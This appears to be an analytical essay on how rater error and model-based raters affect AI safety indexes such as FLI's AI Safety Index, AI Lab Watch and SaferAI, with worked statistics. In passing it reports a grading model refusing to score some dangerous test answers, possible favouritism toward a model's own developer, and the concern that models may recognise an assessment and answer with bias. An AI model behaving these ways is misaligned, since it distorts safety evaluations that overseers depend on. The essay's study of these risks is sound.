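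Both newer panels gave surprisingly low figures for ransom payments. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, although the question was about the size of a payment when a victim pays. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. The same misreading would put an estimate 70% below $550,000, which matches the largest gap in SaferAI's own comparison, but Murray and colleagues do not say whether it caused that gap.

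Simulated panels make it easier to find and fix such a problem within a study, because reconvening human experts is slow and they remember their earlier answers. But personas can also share a mistake. Here, four personas meant to represent different experts misread the question in the same way, and their agreement made the wrong answer look more reliable.

### Why copies of a model agree

Suppose each rater's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of *k* ratings is then:

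Var(mean) = σ² [1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)ρ]

If ρ is 0, the variance of the panel's average is σ²/*k*, as the Spearman–Brown formula assumes. If ρ is positive, that variance cannot fall below ρσ², however many raters the panel has. The spread of ratings within the panel does not show this shared error, because the expected variance between raters is only σ²(1 − ρ). As the correlation rises, the panel therefore looks more certain even though its average becomes less accurate.

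For example, suppose σ is 10 points for both people and a language model, but ρ is 0.2 for people and 0.8 for personas on the same model.

| | Five people | Five personas on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread between raters | 8.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Standard error implied by the spread | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| True standard error of the average | 6.0 points | 9.2 points |

The simulated panel has half the spread of the human panel but a larger error. Even an unlimited number of personas would have a standard error of 8.9 points, compared with 7.7 for two people. The simulated panel could still be more accurate if the model were a better individual rater. With a σ of 6 points, five personas would have a standard error of 5.5, slightly lower than that of the five people.

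The correlations in this example are invented, but *Scalable Delphi* contains evidence that personas add little diversity. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas saw a summary of the panel's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. If two models are 4.4 points apart, at least one must be wrong by 2.2 points or more, which is over four times the typical disagreement within a panel.

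The personas' stated ranges were also unreliable, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time in the benchmark tests. *Scalable Delphi* recommends treating disagreement between models and the spread before any feedback as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

Combining ratings from several models should help if their errors are less correlated, but developers train them on much of the same text. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking's preferences between AI outputs matched the majority preference of human experts 75.3% of the time. A majority vote of GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, all since superseded, matched it 69.2% of the time. The margin of error is too wide to show that voting reduced agreement with the experts, but there is no sign that it helped.

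### Scoring governance documents

Models have done better at finding specific statements in documents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied whether 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge AI risks. They had GPT-5.2, since superseded, read 7,085 passages from company documents and label which of 24 risks, if any, each passage acknowledged. People then independently coded a sample of 500 passages.

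Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any risk was between 0.64 and 0.88 for GPT-5.2 paired with a person, and between 0.43 and 0.72 for two people. A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if it makes fewer careless mistakes. These results are good evidence that GPT-5.2 could replace a second human coder on this task, though agreement scores would not reveal a misreading that the model and the people shared.

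A person reviewed the model's labels and then made the final decision about each company and risk. Reviewers catch wrong labels more easily than passages the model wrongly skipped, so the results could understate how much companies say about AI risks. This could inflate the paper's headline figure, that 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risks.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) relied on about 26,000 scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rated how well 684 federal documents covered 24 risks and 14 economic sectors, on a scale from 1 (no coverage) to 3 (good coverage). The project that produced the scores had chosen this model after comparing several models with expert reviewers on only six documents. That sample yields 228 scores to compare, but six documents cannot represent the full variety of laws,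 executive orders and agency guidance.

The rubric also contains distinctions that a model could easily miss. For example, a document that sets up an oversight body counts as covering the risk of "governance failure" only if it explains how oversight might fail. A model that missed this rule would repeat the mistake in hundreds of documents, whereas a team of human coders would probably make it less consistently.

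Models do worse when the rubric calls for a broad judgement. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) asked five open-weight models to score the similarity of pairs of AI safety policy documents from governments and international bodies, from 0 to 5 on 15 topics such as security and transparency. The models were Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Next, Gemma 3, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron Nano 3, all weaker than today's leading models. Three AI safety researchers scored two pairs in the same way.

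The models' scores differed from the researchers' by 1 to 2 points on average, while the researchers' published scores differed from each other by only 0.8 points. Human disagreement alone therefore can't explain the gap. The choice of model also affected the results more than the choice of researcher. Semitsu and colleagues think that adding scored examples and more detailed definitions to the prompt would help. Organisers also use these to train human raters.

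Small changes to a prompt can also affect a model's ratings. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) tested small models on questions about compliance with European rules, using 49 cases that people had annotated. Phi4-mini agreed with the annotations 69.1% of the time and Mistral 7B 51.5%. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. An index that uses a model should therefore score a sample of documents with the questions in several orders and publish how much the scores change.

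Models can also refuse to give a score. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, graded AI systems' answers in tests related to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Both agreed with human raters about as well as the human raters agreed with each other, but Claude refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. If a model mostly refuses to grade dangerous material, its average will leave out the answers that matter most for safety.

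### Searching for evidence

For the 2025 FMTI, Wan and colleagues used a search agent that ran on Claude 4, which has since been superseded. On average, the agent found more relevant information than people did on 13 indicators per company and missed relevant information that people had found on 8.

The agent was most useful for facts scattered across many web pages, such as how a company distributes its model and monitors its use. It added information on 3 to 14 indicators of this kind per company. It added almost nothing on training data and computing power, and missed information on up to 8 of those indicators. Wan and colleagues suggest that finding such facts usually requires reading a few technical documents closely.

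The human searchers' mistakes were mostly omissions, but the agent also returned material that looked relevant and was not. The team had to check every item and often needed expert knowledge to tell the difference. It makes sense for the agent to search and for people to check the results, because people can reject irrelevant documents but cannot judge ones that nobody has found.

### New versions and conflicts of interest

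Developers regularly replace their models, and a new version may apply the same rubric more harshly. For an index, this is a sudden form of rater drift. When one member of a human panel leaves, the others provide some continuity, but switching models changes all of an index's simulated raters at once.

As with human raters, the publisher can measure the shift by rescoring old evidence. Rescoring a whole archive would take people months, but a model can do it quickly. The publisher should rescore the evidence before the developer withdraws the old version, or use an open-weight model and keep a copy. Rescoring may still mislead if the new model learned the index's earlier scores during training.

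A model may also be biased when it assesses its own developer. The FMTI's search agent ran on Claude 4, and one of its tasks was to find what Anthropic had disclosed about Claude 4. The team's own search and checks left little risk of bias, but the risk would be greater in an index that let the model assign the final scores.

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), language models graded their own and each other's explanations of payment risks. Some models gave themselves lower scores than the other models gave them, and these models agreed best with 26 human experts. The study covered only five explanations, and a model may treat its own writing differently from its developer's safety record.

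A publisher can test for favouritism by comparing the model's scores with those of human raters. If the model scores other companies 3 points higher than people do, it is probably lenient. If it scores its own developer 8 points higher, the extra 5 points may be favouritism, provided that the pattern holds across many indicators. Leaving out each model's score for its own developer would remove this bias, but if the excluded model were harsher than the rest, its developer's average would rise. The publisher would therefore also have to correct for harshness.

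Jackson and colleagues raise a broader concern about circularity, because the models that estimate AI risk are the same kind of system as those that may cause it. More capable models may also recognise when they are part of a risk assessment and give biased answers. They do not think these problems rule out simulated experts, since human experts are scarce, but they call for rigorous validation and human oversight. Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to be more sceptical of a model's estimate than of a human expert's, even when the two are equally accurate.

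## How rater error affects a composite safety index

Combining many grades into one number cancels only some of the raters' errors. Readers can follow this process in the AI Safety Index because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes a grade for each domain and explains how it calculates the total.

### From domain grades to an overall score

In Summer 2026, Anthropic received a C+ (2.3 points) for Risk Assessment, a B− (2.7) for both Current Harms and Safety Frameworks, a D+ (1.3) for Existential Safety, a B (3.0) for Governance and Accountability, and a B+ (3.3) for Information Sharing. These six grades average 2.55 points, but the published score is 2.66.

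Mistral's five Fs and one D− would average 0.12, but its published score is 0.33. The likely reason is that FLI averages the reviewers' grades as numbers and then rounds down to get the letters. A domain average of 2.69 would appear as a C+ although it is almost a B−. The letters are least informative for the weakest companies, because an F covers everything below 0.7.

| Company | Score | Grade |
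|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Anyone who recalculated the scores from the domain letters would put Alibaba Cloud (0.68) ahead of Z.ai (0.57).

### The error in a gap between two companies

FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so estimating the error requires assumptions. Suppose the same five reviewers grade every company in all six domains. Suppose also that, apart from the reviewer's general harshness, each grade has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between a B and a C+. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of how FLI's reviewers behave.

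If all the errors are independent, they shrink at each stage of averaging:

- The standard error of a domain average is 0.7/√5 = 0.31.
- The standard error of the overall score, which averages six domains, is 0.31/√6 = 0.13.
- The standard error of the gap between two companies is 0.13 × √2 = 0.18.

Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would then have a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.73, so it would probably be real.

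But a reviewer who distrusts a company may mark it down in every domain. If each reviewer's error for a company is the same in all six domains, averaging them does not reduce it. The standard error of the overall score stays at 0.31, and the standard error of the gap between two companies is 0.31 × √2 = 0.44. The interval for Anthropic's lead then runs from −0.49 to 1.25, which includes zero, so the panel's scores would not show which of the two companies was better.

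A general formula covers the cases in between:

standard error of a gap = *s* √(2[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *km*)

Here *s* is the spread of 0.7, *k* is the number of reviewers, *m* is the number of domains, and ρ is the correlation between a reviewer's errors for the same company in two domains. A correlation of 0.5 gives a standard error of 0.34. Rotating reviewers so that seven of them shared each company's 30 grades about equally would lower the worst case only from 0.44 to 0.38, which is still as large as Anthropic's lead.

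The table shows the probability that a second panel of the same kind, given the same evidence, would reverse the order of two companies ranked next to each other.

| Pair | Gap | Reversal if errors are independent | Reversal if opinions carry across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | 7% | 27% |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | 15% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | Under 1% | 14% |
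| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | 4% | 24% |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | 48% | 49% |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 0.22 | 19% | 36% |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.18 | 24% | 39% |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.14 | 29% | 41% |

The figures for the last few pairs are probably too high, because reviewers can't give less than an F, so their grades for very weak companies are likely to vary by less than 0.7 points. The order of the fifth and sixth places is close to random on any assumption. If one of five reviewers raised Alibaba Cloud's grade in one domain by one step (0.3 points), its overall score would rise by 0.01 and tie with Z.ai's.

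Finance provides evidence on how much raters' opinions in one domain affect their scores in others. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared ratings of 924 companies by six agencies that score environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance for investors. They found a "rater effect", also known as a halo effect, in which a company that scored high in one category tended to score high in others rated by the same agency. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after accounting for the company and the category.

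Some of the agencies' disagreements cancelled out. Their scores correlated at an average of 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, but 0.53 for the environment as a whole. The right standard error for an AI index therefore probably lies between the two extremes, though agencies with many analysts may behave differently from individual reviewers.

### When harshness cancels

These calculations omit a reviewer's general harshness because it does not change the gaps between companies when every reviewer grades every company. If one of five reviewers grades every company half a point too low in every domain, all nine overall scores fall by 0.1.

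But if that reviewer skipped one company in one domain, that company's average in the domain would be 0.1 too high relative to the others. Its overall score would be 0.017 too high, which is more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Harshness also narrows the gap between strong and weak companies, because a harsh reviewer can turn a C into a D but can't lower an F.

### Letters near a boundary

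Harshness also affects letter grades, even when it leaves the ranking unchanged. Five of the nine companies are within 0.05 points of a grade boundary. Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B−, OpenAI is 0.02 short of a C+ and xAI is 0.05 short of a D−. Google DeepMind is 0.01 above the cutoff for a C, and Meta is 0.02 above the cutoff for a D+. Three companies would have moved up a grade if the whole panel had scored 0.05 points higher, and two would have moved down if it had scored 0.05 points lower. FLI's report lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

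One of FLI's main findings is that three companies failed, one each from the United States (xAI), China and Europe. With five reviewers per domain, raising five of xAI's 30 grades by one step each would bring it up to a D−, and no American company would have failed. The index would still show that weak safety practice is not confined to one region, but the finding that all three regions had a failing company depends on a difference much smaller than the likely error.

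FLI publishes the numerical score beside the letter grade, which lets readers see these near misses. A margin of error would help more, because two decimal places suggest a precision that seven reviewers are unlikely to achieve.

### Different weights

FLI gives the six domains equal weight, which others could reasonably dispute. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophe might give Existential Safety half the total weight.

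Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade than all six of the other companies in each of the six domains, so no set of domain weights could put any of those six companies above any of the three leaders. This does not rule out rater error, because reviewers with a high opinion of the leaders might have favoured them in every domain.

Within the top group, OpenAI leads Anthropic only in Risk Assessment. Both have a C+ in that domain, so OpenAI's lead must be less than 0.4 points. Even if the lead were close to 0.4 points, Risk Assessment would need about 57% of the total weight for OpenAI to overtake Anthropic, assuming the other domains shared the rest equally.

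Meta's fourth place is less secure. Z.ai has a C− for Current Harms and Meta has a D−, so Z.ai would overtake Meta if that domain counted for somewhere between 38% and 49% of the total. A reader who thinks actual harm matters more than policies and plans might choose a weight that large.

### Testing whether the ranks hold

FLI could test its ranking without revealing anyone's grades. For each pair of companies, it would subtract each reviewer's average grade for one from the same reviewer's average for the other. The spread of these differences shows how secure the gap is. Two imaginary panels of five could both give Anthropic a lead of 0.38:

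| Panel | Anthropic's lead according to each reviewer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1, −0.3 | −0.22 to 0.98 |
| United | 0.45, 0.40, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.31 to 0.45 |

The published scores would be identical, but only the panel whose raters agreed would give good evidence that Anthropic was ahead. This calculation includes any opinions that raters carry across domains, so nobody has to guess the correlation.

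FLI could test the whole ranking at once with a bootstrap. A computer draws seven reviewers at random from the panel of seven, allowing repeats, so one reviewer may count twice and another not at all. It recalculates the nine scores, repeats this several thousand times and counts how often each company takes each place. FLI could then report, for example, that a company came fourth in 60% of the draws and fifth in 25%.

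The computer has to draw whole reviewers, keeping each reviewer's grades together. Drawing single grades would ignore that a reviewer's general opinion of a company affects many of the grades they give it, and would produce margins closer to 0.18, which is too small. With only seven reviewers, even the correct method makes the standard error about 7% too small. The method also needs a rule for draws that leave a domain without a reviewer.

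A simpler check is to remove one reviewer at a time. If leaving out one reviewer made OpenAI and Google DeepMind change places, readers should know that their order depended on that person. The same program could also test thousands of different domain weights.

Nine companies make 36 pairs, so a few gaps may look convincing by chance. If all nine were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would still find about two false differences on average. FLI should therefore set a stricter standard for individual pairs or report a range of ranks for each company.

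Earlier editions provide only a weak test. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76, and the same three have led in the same order since. But the panel has changed little, so reviewers may have repeated their earlier opinions.

None of these tests would detect a bias that the whole panel shares, and Axios points out that several of the reviewers have significant concerns about advanced AI. FLI would have to invite reviewers with different views to find out whether those concerns affect the ranks.

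### Three indexes, three orders

The panel's scores can be checked against those of other publishers. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rates what companies do to avert catastrophic risks, in seven weighted categories. In SaferAI's ratings of written safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They note that AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A copy of AI Lab Watch (2025) archived that July has Google DeepMind at 21%.

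| Company | FLI, Summer 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 27% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 17% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 1.23 | 3% | 16% |
| Meta | 1.06 | 5% | 21% |

All three indexes rank Anthropic first, but they agree on no other place. The rank correlations between pairs of indexes are 0.7 or 0.8, but with only five companies, about one random order in nine would have a correlation of 0.7 or higher with a given order.

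Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings is sensitive to how the four dimensions are weighted. Google DeepMind scored 7 points higher on risk treatment, and Meta scored 1, 6 and 3 points higher on the other three dimensions. Raising the weight of risk treatment from a quarter to a third, with the rest shared equally, would put Google DeepMind ahead.

The 16-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta on AI Lab Watch is much harder to explain by weights. Google DeepMind scored higher in every category, so no choice of weights would put Meta ahead. About 8 of the 16 points come from risk assessment, which covers whether companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 4 come from support for safety research. SaferAI's ratings count the tests a company has run and the research it has published only if its framework contains a relevant commitment.

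Stelling and colleagues say their order differs because of scope, but one comparison casts doubt on whether scope fully explains this. The Safety Frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's four dimensions. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ in that domain and Meta a D+, a difference of at least 0.6 points. The two panels were judging much the same thing and still put the companies in a different order.

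FLI's reviewers and Stelling and colleagues may have applied different standards. FLI's report praised Meta for outcome-based thresholds but judged its trigger for action too high. Stelling and colleagues score whether a framework contains a commitment, and acknowledge that a company could score well by defining a threshold too high to be useful. FLI's reviewers could also have let their general opinion of each company influence their scores in this domain. Giving them the frameworks with the companies' names removed would help show which explanation is right, although some reviewers would recognise the text.

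### How much of the disagreement is rater error?

Berg and colleagues developed a way to divide disagreement between indexes into three parts: scope (what an index covers), measurement (how it scores each item), and weight (how much each item counts).

| | Index 1 | Index 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 60 (weight 50%) | 80 (weight 50%) |
| Governance | 40 (weight 50%) | 40 (weight 25%) |
| Research | Not covered | 90 (weight 25%) |
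| Total | 50 | 72.5 |

Changing Index 1 into Index 2 one step at a time shows where the 22.5-point gap comes from. Replacing Index 1's testing score with 80 raises its total to 60, so measurement accounts for 10 points. Giving testing twice the weight of governance, as Index 2 does, raises the total to 66.7, so weight accounts for 6.7. Adding research raises it to 72.5, so scope accounts for the remaining 5.8. A different order of changes would alter the split somewhat.

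Berg and colleagues had to do this for 709 indicators, which the six ESG agencies had organised in incompatible ways. They sorted the indicators into 64 shared categories, plus separate ones for items that only one agency covered. They then estimated each agency's weights from its published ratings. Their reconstructed formulas explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the original ratings.

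The agencies' overall ratings had correlations of 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The small share for weight is surprising because the agencies had very different priorities. Two of them shared none of their three most important categories.

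If disagreement among AI indexes split the way it does among ESG ratings, 44% of it would come from scope and weight. That part would remain even if the raters were perfectly reliable, because the publishers would have asked them different questions.

Only part of the 56% for measurement is rater error. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits, and both could record their figures correctly. But some of the disagreement must be error. Whether the same person is chair and chief executive is public record, yet two agencies' scores for it had a correlation of only 0.59. The correlation for membership of the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies, was 0.92, when it should have been close to 1.

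Rater error therefore probably explains less than 56% of the disagreement between ESG ratings. The share for AI indexes could be quite different. The three indexes above have only five companies in common, which is far too few to estimate dozens of weights. FLI also has no grades for individual indicators. Publishers could learn more by exchanging a small sample of cases. If SaferAI's researchers and AI Lab Watch's author scored the same documents on the same ten questions, any differences would come from measurement alone.

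Berg and colleagues' result also suggests that publishers of AI indexes should focus less on weights. Arguments about these indexes often concern weights, which are easy to see and change, but making all the weights identical in the ESG ratings would have removed very little of the disagreement.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last in Summer 2026, objects to what the index measures. It releases its models' weights, so customers can download, modify and run the models on their own computers. The company told Axios that the index penalises this approach, because customers decide how to deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that outsiders can examine open models, which limits the power of a few companies to decide in private what is safe.

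Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, replied that the institute had "reached out many, many times" but Mistral had not answered its survey, according to *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, an AFP report carried by eNCA. The lack of a response explains why FLI had little evidence about Mistral's internal practices, but his reply does not answer the objection that the questions suit closed models better.

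The objection has some basis. One indicator asks whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning (further training). A company can do this on its own servers but has little control over a model that people have downloaded. In Winter 2025, FLI advised Meta to take "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights". A reviewer who shares that view may regard openness itself as a safety failing.

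But this indicator can't explain Mistral's last place. It is one of nine in Current Harms, so with equal weighting it makes up about 1.9% of the overall score. Changing an F to an A on it would add 0.07 points and leave Mistral last, at 0.40. FLI also found no safety framework and no published whistleblowing policy at Mistral, and a company that releases its models' weights can still write both.

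A different rubric can favour open developers. Stanford CRFM reports that in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the five developers with open weights scored higher than the eight closed ones, both overall and in every domain. But Mistral earned no points for basic information about its model, such as its size and architecture. This weakens Mistral's claim that openness allows outside scrutiny, since people can run a downloaded model without knowing how the company made it.

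The dispute is about validity, so adding reviewers would not settle it. FLI could instead calculate Mistral's score with and without the indicators that an open developer can't satisfy, but it would first need separate grades for the indicators. It would also have to decide whether being unable to control a released model is a real risk that the index should count or something the index penalizes unfairly. People's answers will depend on their views of open models.

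### Is a rough index still useful?

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that introduced the revised AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman defends publishing imprecise scores. He doesn't "feel great about the numbers" and sees the site mainly as a collection of information, but he considers the numbers "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute. One reader asked him to drop the percentages, arguing that nobody could tell what a score of 37% or 100% meant.

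A single score is hard to interpret when the scale has no clear meaning, but comparisons between scores can still be informative. The nine overall scores in the AI Safety Index have a variance of 0.71. In the pessimistic example, where reviewers' opinions carry over fully from one domain to another, error contributes about 0.10 of that variance. The reliability of the scores would then be (0.71 − 0.10)/0.71 = 0.86, which is good by most conventions. Among the top three scores, the variance is 0.107 and error would account for 0.098 of it, so reliability would be only 0.08.

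The grades could therefore be good enough to separate Anthropic from Mistral but nearly useless for choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI. An investor who wants to avoid the weakest companies could use the index even under pessimistic assumptions about rater error. FLI could reduce misuse by grouping companies whose scores it can't reliably separate, instead of ranking them from first to ninth.

Public scores may also change what companies do. Tegmark told Axios that the index was already influencing discussions inside companies, and noted that more than half of them now answer the survey. He has an interest in saying so, and answering a survey is much easier than improving safety practices. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that organisations often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators.

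Disagreement between indexes could weaken this effect. Berg and colleagues warn that mixed signals from ESG agencies reduce companies' incentive to improve, and that executives may aim for a good score on one rating while neglecting problems it doesn't cover. Meta, for instance, could raise its SaferAI score by rewriting its framework without running any more safety tests.

Detailed findings avoid some of these problems. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies' frameworks earned 0% for internal audit. A company can check such a finding against its own documents and act on it, regardless of whether its overall score should have been 20% or 21%.
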